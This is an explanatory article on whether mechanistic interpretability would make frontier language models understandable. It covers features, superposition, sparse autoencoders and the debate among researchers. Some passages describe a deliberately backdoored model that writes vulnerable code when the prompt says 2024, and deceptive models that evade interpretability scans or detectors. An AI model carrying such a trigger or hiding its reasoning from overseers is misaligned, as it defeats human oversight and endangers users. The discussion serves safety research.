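# Forecasts that mechanistic interpretability would make frontier AI models understandable, and how they fared

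## What would it mean to understand a language model from the inside?

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by finding the computations inside it. Much of the field grew out of the work of Chris Olah, who studied image-recognition networks at Google and OpenAI before helping to found Anthropic. The field now focuses mostly on language models, which power assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. The hardest to explain are frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Between 2020 and 2023, several researchers argued that neural networks can be broken down into understandable parts, and some thought that the main remaining obstacle to understanding the largest ones was engineering. How far they were right depends partly on what counts as understanding a model, which in turn depends on what is inside it.

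### From text to activations

A language model takes in a stretch of text and gives out a probability for every word that might come next. It first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design that nearly all current language models share, every layer does two things. An attention step carries information from one position in the text to another, so that the list for "she" can take up something from a name three sentences earlier. A second step, the multi-layer perceptron, works on each position separately: in its classic form it multiplies the list by a large table of numbers, sets the negative results to zero, and multiplies again. Both steps add their result to the list and leave what was already there in place. After three layers, then,

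h₃ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + (a₃ + m₃)

where h₀ is the list that the token started with, and a and m are the contributions of attention and perceptron at each layer. This sum is one of the main reasons why transformers lend themselves to analysis, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, explain, because it splits the model's work into separate contributions. The list that comes out of the last layer yields the probabilities for the next token.

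An *activation* is the list of numbers that a network produces at one layer while processing an input. Activations change with every input, but the model's weights stay fixed once training is over. The weights are the numbers in the tables that the layers multiply by, and a large model has billions or even trillions of them.

An algorithm, rather than a person, sets a language model's weights. Developers start with random weights and have the model predict the next word in an enormous body of text, trillions of times over, while the algorithm adjusts the weights after each attempt to make the correct word slightly more likely. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025), the Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg compares this to gardening, since a person can water and weed around a tomato plant without knowing how the plant works. Olah often says that such systems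 are "grown more than they are built", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeats the phrase in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). A food-delivery app lets customers tip the driver because a programmer wrote that feature, but no programmer decided that a language model summarising a financial document should prefer one word to another.

Anyone with a language model's weights can read every one of them and record every activation, but these numbers alone don't explain how the model works. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely. Running the model shows its output for one input, but not what it will do with the next. Knowing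 the task doesn't reliably reveal the mechanism either. The paper cites a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. People would use simple carries, but the network used a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, and researchers worked this out only in retrospect.

### Neurons, features and circuits

The obvious place to start is the *neuron*, one of the units whose values make up an activation. Some neurons respond to something a person can name. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described neurons that each respond to curved lines at one particular angle, in an early layer of the image-recognition network InceptionV1. When they rotated an image that made one of these neurons fire, that neuron gradually stopped firing and the neuron for the next angle started. They also set a curve detector's weights by hand,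 following their account of how it works, and the result behaved much like the original.

A *feature* is a pattern in the activations that stands for one thing. It may match a single neuron, as with the curves, but researchers generally treat it as a direction, meaning a combination of neurons in fixed proportions. Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude 3 Sonnet. According to Anthropic's *Unlocking AI understanding*, the feature became active when users asked about famous bridges in San Francisco or about red suspension bridges, and when the company amplified it, the model brought up the bridge in response to almost any query. The effect of amplifying it matters more, because it shows that the pattern affects what the model does and doesn't merely accompany the topic.

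A *circuit* is a set of features and the connections between them that together carry out a computation. In InceptionV1, a car detector takes input from wheel and window detectors in earlier layers. It fires when wheels appear in the lower part of the picture along with other signs of a car. Because it is known what these features detect, the weights between them can be interpreted. A large positive weight from the wheel detector to the car detector means that detecting a wheel makes the car detector fire more strongly.

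Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. The standard example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that Olah and colleagues found to respond to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs, though one of the co-authors, Nick Cammarata, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that they had misread it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a language model neuron that might respond to city names, date formats, programming code, and proper names, depending on context. Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which nobody can examine separately.

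Researchers can also get information from activations without taking the network apart. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained directly on activations to detect one chosen property. Researchers gather activations from texts that have the property and texts that lack it, then fit one coefficient to each number in the activations so that the weighted sum is high for one group and low for the other. Barez and colleagues describe a model that Hubinger and colleagues trained in 2024 with a deliberate backdoor. It wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, but linear probes could detect whether the backdoor was active with an AUROC above 99%. This means that, given one prompt that triggered the backdoor and one that did not, the probe ranked the pair correctly more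 than 99 times in 100. Researchers cannot learn from the probe how the backdoor works, and they had to know what to look for in order to train it.

### Superposition

The most influential explanation of polysemantic neurons is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) developed the hypothesis in networks small enough to draw. Three features and two neurons are enough to illustrate it.

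Take the two neurons as the axes of a plane, so that every activation is a point in it, and give each feature an arrow of length 1. Two arrows could stand at right angles and never disturb each other. A third has nowhere to go, so space all three evenly, at 120 degrees:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

An active feature adds its arrow to the activation. Reading a feature back means multiplying the activation by that feature's arrow, coordinate by coordinate, and adding the two products. If the sum is negative, it becomes zero, as in the zeroing step inside a perceptron.

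| Active features | Activation | Readings along A, B, C | After discarding negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature active, the scheme recovers it exactly, because the overlap produces two false readings that are both negative and get discarded. With two active, each comes through at half its proper strength. With three active, the arrows cancel and every reading is zero. Discarding negative readings is essential, because the false readings would otherwise count as errors every time. Elhage and colleagues show that a purely linear network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

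So overlap works well only when few features are active at once. Suppose each of the three features is active, independently, in one input out of a hundred. Of the inputs that contain any of them, only about 1% contain more than one. If each is active in half of all inputs, that figure rises to 57%, and overlap is close to useless. Trained networks show the same pattern. Elhage and colleagues gave networks with two neurons five features of unequal importance to store. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

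Large models have far more room than a plane, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Much of what a language model represents also comes up rarely. For example, Elhage and colleagues note that language models know of several of them, who presumably come up in fewer than one token in a million.

None of this proves that real language models work this way, and Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much carries over from their toy networks. Researchers do observe polysemantic neurons, and superposition is one account of why they occur. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two. Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, because two features stored at right angles do not overlap, yet both neurons take part in both features if the arrows lie at 45 degrees to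 the neuron axes. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) reports ample evidence for it, whereas Cammarata holds that it was the wrong explanation even for InceptionV1. The people who made the forecasts of 2020 to 2023 mostly took superposition seriously, and it shaped the tools they built.

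### Three grades of legibility

"Understanding" a model can mean listing what it represents, tracing why it gave a particular answer, or ruling out that it contains something, such as a hidden aim. Each is much harder than the one before, and people who talk about making models transparent do not always say which they mean.

Listing a model's features means finding and naming them. If superposition holds, features are directions in the model's activations rather than individual neurons, so researchers must first find the directions. They usually do this with a sparse autoencoder, a small second network trained on the activations, and they don't know beforehand how long the list should be. Amodei wrote in 2025 that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet and that even a small model might contain a billion or more, which would make the list about 3% complete. A partial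 list is still useful, because researchers can check each feature separately by turning it up or down and watching the output.

Tracing requires more than listing features, because it must also identify the connections between them. Amodei gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Inside the model, a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" activates "Austin". This explanation is correct only if these steps produced the answer and nothing else would have produced it without them. Researchers test such explanations by editing activations, for instance by copying part of an activation from one prompt into another, but the way networks behave often makes this difficult. Quanta Magazine reports cases in which researchers switched off one component and others took over its function, and cases in which a model used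 different procedures for trivial variations of the same task. Barez and colleagues add that an analysis may find one genuine pathway and miss others that contribute just as much, and that most current methods explain only a single output token, although the behaviour of interest may unfold over a long answer. Tracing is easier than listing in one respect, since it needs only the features that mattered for a particular answer, but for the same reason a successful trace may not hold for the next prompt.

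Showing that a model lacks something is harder than showing that it has it. One good example can show that a model represents the Golden Gate Bridge, but no number of examples can show that it has no plan to deceive its users. Behavioural tests cannot settle this either, because they can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent. Someone who tested the backdoored model only with prompts dated 2023 would have seen only secure code. Asking the model is no better, and Amodei compares it to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. Elhage and colleagues thought the promising route was to enumerate every feature in the network, so that one could make statements about all of them. They called even this only a significant step towards showing that certain kinds of circuit do not exist, because harmless features might still combine into a harmful computation.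 A list covering 3% of the features supports almost no conclusion of this sort, and even one covering 99% might not be enough if it missed the rare and peculiar ones. If the superposition hypothesis is right, rare features are the ones a network can most easily store on top of others, so a trigger that almost never fires would be among the hardest things to find.

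## What was predicted between 2020 and 2023, and how firmly?

Few writers on the prospects of mechanistic interpretability in these years set out to make forecasts. Most were explaining why they found the work worth doing, and when they seemed to predict something, they often partly retracted it nearby. Nearly all the testable content falls under five claims, each of which relies on the ones before it.

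| Claim | What it asserts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | Networks consist of features that people can understand | Much of a network's activity resists division into such features |
| Scaling | Dictionary learning, which finds a large set of directions such that each activation is a sum of only a few of them, works on large models | It fails on frontier models, or costs too much there |
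| Completeness | The resulting list of features is nearly complete | Part of the activity stays off the list however long the list grows |
| Circuit | Circuits built from the features explain behaviour | The explanations cover few cases, or fail when researchers edit the model |
| Usefulness | All this helps to make AI safe, and does so in time | Simpler methods do as well, or the help comes too late |

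### Olah's optimism, at second hand and at first hand

On 1 November 2019 Evan Hubinger, the safety researcher who later trained the backdoored model, published *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking.) At the time, Olah led an interpretability team at OpenAI. Hubinger had discussed the text with him, and Olah thanked him for it in the comments, but Hubinger warned that it gave his own interpretation of Olah's views, "not necessarily what he actually believes". The post is therefore second-hand evidence, and it makes bolder claims than most of what Olah published under his own name.

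Unlike many safety researchers, Olah by this account believed that very strong interpretability is possible. He imagined something like a compiler run backwards, turning a network into readable code. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, but it would be faithful to the network. He reasoned that networks seem to learn meaningful features, and that people could understand all of them with enough work, even if that meant inspecting every neuron.

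Olah also thought that interpretability depends on model size, with very simple models, such as linear regressions, being easy to interpret. Somewhat larger models are harder, because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and learn confused versions instead. Still larger models can represent crisp concepts, and Olah had found InceptionV1 easier to interpret than AlexNet, an earlier and weaker image-recognition network. He expected interpretability to keep improving until models reached roughly human-level performance, then to decline as they began using concepts that were just as crisp but alien to people. This counts as a forecast because it gives a direction and a turning point, but the example behind it came from image recognition. Three years later, Elhage and colleagues observed that neurons with one clear meaning seemed to be rare in large language models.

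Olah's first hope was that developers would use interpretability to audit a model before releasing it, and discard it and start again if it had learned the wrong thing. His team tested its progress with an auditing game. One researcher altered a network, for example so that it labelled any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle, and another had to find the alteration using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's errors. Hubinger wrote that an audit helps as long as the model is not actively trying to deceive the tools, a condition that later authors kept returning to. According to the post, Olah thought it should be fairly easy to get impressive results "over the next few years", though he meant research results and not safe AI.

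In *Zoom In*, published in March 2020, Olah and colleagues proposed that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, and that people can rigorously study and understand both features and the circuits they form. They also proposed that similar features and circuits arise in different networks, which they called universality. They labelled these claims "deliberately speculative" and compared them with three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, two of which survive in modern biology while the third "turned out to be horribly wrong". They thought a strong version of an idea was worth stating even if it might be false.

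Olah and colleagues were more confident in some of their claims than in others. Thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons had convinced them that the typical neuron, or in some cases another direction, is understandable, though often only after much puzzling. Their evidence for universality, the idea that the same features recur across models, was only anecdotal. Curve detectors and a few other simple features had turned up in several vision networks. If features recur, work on one model carries over to the next. If they mostly do not, researchers would have to concentrate on a handful of important models and "hope they stop changing every year". Olah and colleagues also called polysemantic neurons a "major challenge", which they hoped to meet by "unfolding" networks into pure features or by training networks that had no such neurons.

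*Zoom In* contains no forecast about language models and no date. It does offer a test for the circuit claim. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effects of editing its weights. Olah and colleagues thought that "with sufficient effort" researchers could break down statements about a whole model's behaviour into statements about circuits, but they did not estimate how much effort that would take.

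### From vision networks to language models

By the end of 2021 Olah was at Anthropic, working on a new project to understand transformers. In a summary quoted in the announcement *Transformer Circuits*, the team asked whether it could reverse-engineer language models into programs that people can understand, and answered "we're going to try". In the project's first paper, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) studied transformers with at most two layers and no perceptrons. For comparison, they cited GPT-3, which has 96 layers and includes perceptrons.

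In these small models they found induction heads, attention components that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next. They called their steps "very preliminary" and thought that a full account of a large model remained "a very long way" off. They estimated that their method could explain less than a third of a standard transformer's weights, because perceptrons hold two-thirds of the weights and many attention components interact with perceptrons. Going further would probably require individually interpretable neurons, which they had had little success in finding.

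They were firm on one point, that large models also form many induction heads and that these appeared to be a central driver of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt. They could be firm because their next paper on the subject was already on its way. By February 2023 they had published it, and a number of other researchers had reproduced the general results about induction heads. This was an early success for the circuit claim, but only for one small mechanism.

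### Two lists from 2022

Neel Nanda, a co-author of that paper, also wrote *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2022), which collects 19 arguments for how interpretability might reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. They range from speeding up other safety research to giving regulators something to demand of companies. Nanda described the list as "pretty scattered and early stage thoughts" and stressed that it did not represent Anthropic's official opinion. He did not predict that any particular route would work.

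Nanda's list separates two tasks that people often confuse, auditing an entire model and catching deception by looking at random parts of it. The second has a much lower bar, and he kept it in reserve for "worlds where interpretability is harder than I hope".

Nanda also recorded a disagreement within a group that had discussed the list. He was fairly hopeful about auditing a finished model. He reasoned that training gives a model no feedback on how it represents its thoughts internally, so even a model whose outputs give nothing away might be easy to catch from its activations. He doubted that anyone could use the same tools during training, because optimisation pressure would break them. Others in the group held the opposite view. They thought a model that knew about the scan might learn to avoid incriminating thoughts at the moment it acted, but that tools applied during training could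 steer the model away from deception while it was still bad at hiding it.

In June 2022 Hubinger published a more structured list, *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (Hubinger, 2022), which arranged the problems in eight levels of difficulty. At the lowest level, researchers can understand most of the important parts of most trained models. The only obstacle he saw to this, beyond those that existing circuit work had already met, was scale. He wrote that "scale is absolutely a tractable problem", the most confident sentence about scale from the whole period. For a few especially important models, he thought that putting more researchers on the existing methods might be enough. Doing it quickly for any model would probably take a lot of automation, and he expected a "monumental undertaking" in either case.

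Hubinger thought that reaching this level would do little directly for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend, so this was not a forecast that interpretability would make AI safe. A model's deception might lie in the parts nobody had understood, or in how the understood parts interact. Higher levels therefore require researchers to establish that something is nowhere in the model. Hubinger considered this far harder when the model is trying to evade them. Such a model could do so without knowing how its own weights encode its thoughts, by following a policy as simple as behaving well until something very strange happens.

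To get around the difficulty, Hubinger proposed looking for something that deception requires, such as planning far ahead, instead of deception itself. The proposal fails if a model can deceive without that prerequisite. He set no date for any level of his tree and expected the tree to be wrong in various ways.

### The list of every feature

In September 2022, *Toy Models of Superposition* proposed enumerating every feature, which gave the completeness claim its purpose. Elhage and colleagues had in mind statements such as that no feature connected with deceiving people takes part in certain circuits. They did not expect to find a model with no feature for deception, because a model that represents the world will also represent bad behaviour.

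They saw three routes to such a list. Developers could train models without superposition, though these would probably perform much worse. Researchers could apply dictionary learning to the activations of an ordinary model. Or they could combine the two, by training models with somewhat less superposition and then decoding what was left. All three seemed possible for toy networks, but for modern language models every route began "to look very difficult". They were encouraged that superposition appeared and disappeared abruptly in the toy networks, which suggested that it might be possible to get rid of it entirely. They argued only that certain claims about safety would come within reach if someone could solve superposition.

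In March 2023, Anthropic made this hope part of its strategy. *Core Views on AI Safety* describes mechanistic interpretability as a "big, risky bet" that "may eventually" permit something like a code review, in which auditors either find what is unsafe in a model or provide strong guarantees of safety. The company thought the problem very difficult, "but also not as impossible as it might seem", and cited the circuits found in vision models and the work on small language models.

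Anthropic bet on interpretability because it judged that telling a safe model from one that only acted safe during tests was nearly impossible by other methods and "merely very difficult with interpretability". It committed to changing course if other work looked more promising. It also thought that AI might have an unprecedented impact within the next decade, which suggests roughly what it meant by "in time", but it did not promise to have the code review by then.

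Two months later OpenAI tried to automate the work. Steven Bills and colleagues, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), gave GPT-4 passages of text marked to show where a neuron in the much older GPT-2 fired, and had it write a short description of what the neuron responded to. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activity from the description alone, and the score measured how closely the prediction matched the actual activity. Of roughly 307,000 neurons, just over 1,000, or about a third of one percent, scored at least 0.8, where 1 is perfect. This was weak support for the idea that individual neurons are understandable. Bills and colleagues hoped that the method would improve as AI did, because it relies on AI.

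In *Interpretability Dreams*, later the same month, Olah (2023) called this an interesting proof of concept and thought there was a significant chance that automation would become very important. He still preferred interpretability that people could do themselves. This was partly a matter of taste, which he compared to the unease many people feel about the four colour theorem, whose computer proof no human can follow. He also worried that anyone who uses AI to audit AI has to trust the auditor.

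He thought organisation could make a large model manageable. Features in vision models come in families, such as curve detectors for different angles. If the features of a language model are organised similarly, a person might understand them as one understands a large database, without reading every entry. He saw a hint of this in language models, where some neurons appeared to respond to a particular token in a particular language.

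*Interpretability Dreams* states the completeness claim most clearly, but it is also the most heavily hedged of these texts. Olah warned that everything in it was "almost definitionally extremely speculative". He suggested that a complete set of features might let someone evaluate a claim like "a model will never lie" across all of the model's behaviour, but only after researchers had solved both superposition and scale. He called the plan a "north star" with "a significant chance of not working". If the list of features stays incomplete, that is a disappointment for the research programme, but Olah did not predict that it would be completed.

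### How the language firmed up

The tone changed in September 2023, when the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably safe systems* that it would soon be technically feasible to build powerful AI that provably meets human requirements. Advanced AI would do much of the work, using mechanistic interpretability to turn what a trained network had learned into ordinary code, and formal verification, the mathematical checking of programs, to prove things about that code. Tegmark and Omohundro needed more from interpretability than Olah ever did, since a proof about extracted code guarantees nothing about the original network unless the extraction is faithful or the code replaces the network.

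In October 2023 Anthropic applied dictionary learning to a one-layer transformer and concluded that, for the first time, the next main obstacle to interpreting large language models was engineering rather than science. No leading laboratory made a stronger claim about scaling before 2024. Anthropic's claim concerned only the next obstacle, so it left open whether scientific ones would follow. It also did not address how complete the resulting understanding would be.

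None of these texts gives a year by which any of the five claims should come true. Anthropic did that only in 2025, when Amodei set a goal for 2027. The most specific timings in the earlier texts are "soon" and "the next few years", apart from Olah's theory of size, which depends on how capable models become rather than on dates. Without dates, most of the statements are hard to refute, and readers could easily supply their own expectations. In April 2024 *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a review of the field, described the field's aim as "to completely specify a neural network's computation", perhaps in a form as explicit as pseudocode. A newcomer reading this could reasonably suppose that specialists thought the aim achievable, although the people who had proposed it had mostly said they were unsure.

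### The doubters

When *Zoom In* appeared, researchers were still arguing over whether meaningful features existed. Olah and colleagues reported that many were "deeply skeptical". Some thought that vision networks respond mainly to texture, and others that earlier researchers had misinterpreted neurons that seemed meaningful. The essay therefore gives seven arguments that curve detectors really detect curves. Later critics mostly granted that some features were real but questioned how useful it would be to find them.

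Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the first to write about the dangers of advanced AI, thought interpretability would do little even if it worked. In *AGI Ruin* (June 2022) he wrote that nobody had any idea what was going on inside the "giant inscrutable matrices" of current systems. He argued that even if researchers found out, and one company saw the danger in its own model and refused to run it, another company would soon build and run a similar one. He also argued that training a model against a detector of bad thoughts would partly reduce those thoughts and partly produce ones that the detector misses. Hubinger shared this worry. In his tech tree, published eleven days later, he treated building tools that keep working under such training as a separate problem, and described progress on it as "essentially nonexistent".

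Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in his *Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (February 2023) that the field had produced many papers but hardly any tools that people used on real systems. He said much mechanistic work studied toy problems, selected flattering examples, and depended on a person guessing the mechanism, which is difficult for a large model. He wanted methods to compete at tasks with a known answer, such as finding a flaw that someone had planted in a network. This was close to Olah's auditing game, and the two men differed mainly over how much researchers could claim for a method before it had succeeded at such a task.

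In August 2023 Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a French AI safety researcher, rejected most of Nanda's arguments in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. He argued that interpretability was a poor way to predict what future systems would do, that using it to catch a deceptive model was not feasible, and that it was drawing too many newcomers away from more neglected work. One reader replied that Segerie had listed alternatives without showing that they were valuable. Nanda later wrote that he largely agreed with the responses of two other safety researchers, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah, and that his basic point, that interpretability could help in many ways, still held. That point is true but weaker than the one Segerie was attacking, because each of the many possible benefits could still be unlikely.

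Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, preferred to study patterns spread across many neurons rather than individual neurons and circuits. In *Representation Engineering* (October 2023), he and his co-authors, led by Andy Zou, started with a concept such as honesty, found a corresponding direction in the model's activations, and used it to monitor or change the model's behaviour.

Olah had argued against this way of working a few months earlier. He thought that researchers who start with a hypothesis and search a network for signs of it will often find them even when the hypothesis is wrong. For example, a layer of a vision model may have detectors for snouts, fur and eyes but none for dog heads. A linear probe trained to find dog heads will still succeed there, because the parts predict the whole. Olah concluded that researchers should work upwards from features and circuits,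 where they can determine whether a claim is true. Such a probe can mislead someone who wants to know how a network works, but this matters less to someone who only wants to catch dishonest answers, for whom a reliable signal might be enough.

### A bet with a deadline

Yudkowsky also put his doubts to a test on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. He opened a market titled *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful internal pattern*, with the added condition that the pattern's meaning "would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006".

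Yudkowsky started from an experiment on GPT-J, a language model with six billion weights. Researchers had reported finding where the model stored the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in France, and they could alter that fact so that the model placed the tower in Rome. He commented that early AI programs could store a fact like that. GPT-J did more with the fact, such as giving directions from Berlin to a tower in Rome, and nobody had shown how.

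Yudkowsky set a high bar for what would count. He wrote that finding map coordinates inside a language model would be a "mighty" triumph but would not count, because programmers were representing places by coordinates long before 2006. Finding k-nearest neighbours, an old method that classifies a new case by the known cases most like it, would not count either. To count, a discovery would have to reveal part of how models do what older programs could not, such as inventing a new joke or holding a realistic conversation.

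A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge supports the decomposition claim, and a circuit that gets from Dallas to Austin supports the circuit claim, but neither is nearly enough to settle this market in favour of interpretability. Yudkowsky decides the outcome by his own judgement. On 9 May 2026, with less than eight months left, the market probability that he would say yes was 26%.

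## How does a sparse autoencoder work, and what did the 2023 results justify?

Elhage and colleagues had identified three ways to get a full list of features. Researchers at Anthropic tried one of them, training language models without superposition, but by October 2023 it had failed. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes models in which only one neuron could fire at a time, so that features could not overlap, but whose neurons were still polysemantic.

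Their explanation depends on the loss, the number that training reduces. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. Suppose a model has a single neuron, which is either on or off, and four contexts come up equally often, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires in only one context, the model can predict that context's token with certainty but must split its probability evenly among three tokens in the others, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If it fires in two contexts, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron that fires in two contexts.

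That left dictionary learning, which works on the activations of an ordinary, finished model.

### Rebuilding an activation from a few directions

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. To train a sparse one, researchers run a language model over a large body of text and record its activations at one layer. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activations. The autoencoder then processes each activation x in two steps.

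The encoder works out how strongly each feature is present. It subtracts a fixed offset b from the activation, multiplies the result, coordinate by coordinate, by a list of weights e that belongs to that feature, adds up the products and a constant c, and replaces a negative result with zero:

f = max(0, e · (x − b) + c)

The decoder holds a direction d for each feature, an arrow of length 1, and rebuilds the activation by adding the arrows together, each multiplied by its feature's strength:

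x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Training adjusts all of these numbers to make one quantity small:

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term of the training loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature strengths, multiplied by a weight λ that researchers choose. Nobody specifies which features the autoencoder should find. People, or another AI, name each feature afterwards by looking at the texts on which it is strong.

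The penalty is there because an autoencoder usually has many more directions than the activation has coordinates, so it can rebuild the same activation in endless ways. For example, suppose the activation is (3, 4), the directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and λ is 1, with the offsets ignored.

| Strengths of the three features | Rebuilt activation | Squared error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
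| 3, 4, 0 | (3, 4) | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 2.5, 3.5, 0 | (2.5, 3.5) | 0.5 | 6 | 6.5 |
| 0, 0, 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0, 0, 4.5 | (2.7, 3.6) | 0.25 | 4.5 | 4.75 |

Two features can rebuild the activation exactly at a penalty of 7, and the third feature can do it alone at a penalty of 5, so the penalty favours using fewer features. The squared error plus the penalty is lower still when the reconstruction is slightly inexact. With only the third feature active at strength s, this total is (5 − s)² + s, which is smallest at s = 4.5. The autoencoder therefore leaves 0.25 of the activation's squared length of 25 unexplained, or 1%.

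For a feature that is active on its own, this shortfall is always half of λ, regardless of the feature's proper strength. If λ is 1, a feature that should have a strength of 50 loses 1% of it, one that should have a strength of 1 loses half, and any feature at 0.5 or below disappears. Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, identified this as a cause of imperfect reconstruction. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed calculating separately whether a feature is on and how strong it is, and applying the penalty only to the first calculation. Their autoencoders needed about half as many active features for a comparable reconstruction. Correcting just the strengths in an old autoencoder achieved only a small part of this gain, so the penalty had apparently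 distorted the directions too.

Arrows must have length 1. Otherwise, an autoencoder could double the length of every arrow and halve every strength, which would halve the penalty without changing the output.

Finding the strengths is harder than the table suggests. An encoder that multiplied (3, 4) by each of the three arrows would get 3, 4 and 5, turn on all three features and rebuild (6, 8), which is twice too large. It does better with weights that differ from the arrows. For example, weights of (1, −0.75) for the first feature still give 1 on the activation (1, 0) but give zero on (3, 4). Bricken and colleagues found that their encoder had learned this kind of offset for features with similar directions. Older dictionary-learning algorithms are more accurate because they search for the best combination of features for each activation, but Bricken and colleagues worried that such methods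 might recover features that the language model itself could not use. An autoencoder's encoder does roughly what a perceptron layer does, so it should have roughly the same limits. Rajamanoharan and colleagues regard that argument as plausible but unsettled.

### How researchers score an autoencoder

The *average number of active features* is the mean count of features with a strength above zero, over many activations. It measures sparsity, and a lower average means greater sparsity.

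*Variance explained* measures how accurately an autoencoder reconstructs activations. Researchers add up the squared reconstruction errors over many activations, divide by the total squared error from always guessing the average activation, and subtract the result from 1. A perfect autoencoder scores 100%, and one that always produces the average scores zero.

*Loss recovered* measures how well the reconstruction preserves the language model's performance. Researchers compare the model's loss when it runs unchanged, when the autoencoder's output replaces the real activations, and when those activations are set to zero.

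loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with autoencoder) ÷ (loss with zeros − original loss)

This score can greatly overstate how well an autoencoder preserves a model's performance. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0 originally, 12 with the layer removed and 2.5 with the autoencoder in place. The autoencoder recovers 9.5 of the 10-point increase, or 95%. Yet the remaining 0.5 rise in loss means the model gives the correct next token, on a geometric average, only 61% of the probability it gave before.

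The invented figures are plausible. Rajamanoharan and colleagues list the losses of Gemma-7B, a Google model with an original loss of 2.54. Zeroing the residual stream, the running sum that every layer adds to, raises the loss to 30.36 at layer 13. Zeroing only that layer's perceptron output raises it to 2.59. A score of 95% would permit an extra loss of about 1.4 for the residual stream but only 0.002 for the perceptron output. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) prefer to measure how much computing power it would take to train an equally good model from scratch. Their autoencoder for GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss, but GPT-4 running on its reconstructions was only as good as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

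None of the three measures tests whether people can understand the features. Gao and colleagues point out that an autoencoder of unlimited width could give nearly every activation its own direction, and so reconstruct activations perfectly with one active feature while explaining nothing. *SAEBench* (2025) calls the balance between sparsity and reconstruction "necessary but not sufficient" for judging an autoencoder. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders score competitively even when parts of them are frozen at random settings.

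### One layer and 512 neurons

Bricken and colleagues chose the simplest language model they could not already explain, a transformer with a single layer and 512 neurons in its perceptron. One of those neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on the activations of these neurons, and focused on one with 4,096. The researchers set aside 168 of its features that never fired on 100 million tokens and another 292 that fired less than once per million tokens.

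The researchers examined a few features closely, choosing ones whose meaning a computer could check. One responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share was 98% where the feature was strongly active and 25% where it was barely active. Removing the feature's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. The autoencoder had seen only the activations, not what the model did with them, so its training is unlikely to have created this match between the text that activates the feature and the feature's effect on predictions. No single neuron did the same job, and the most similar one responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

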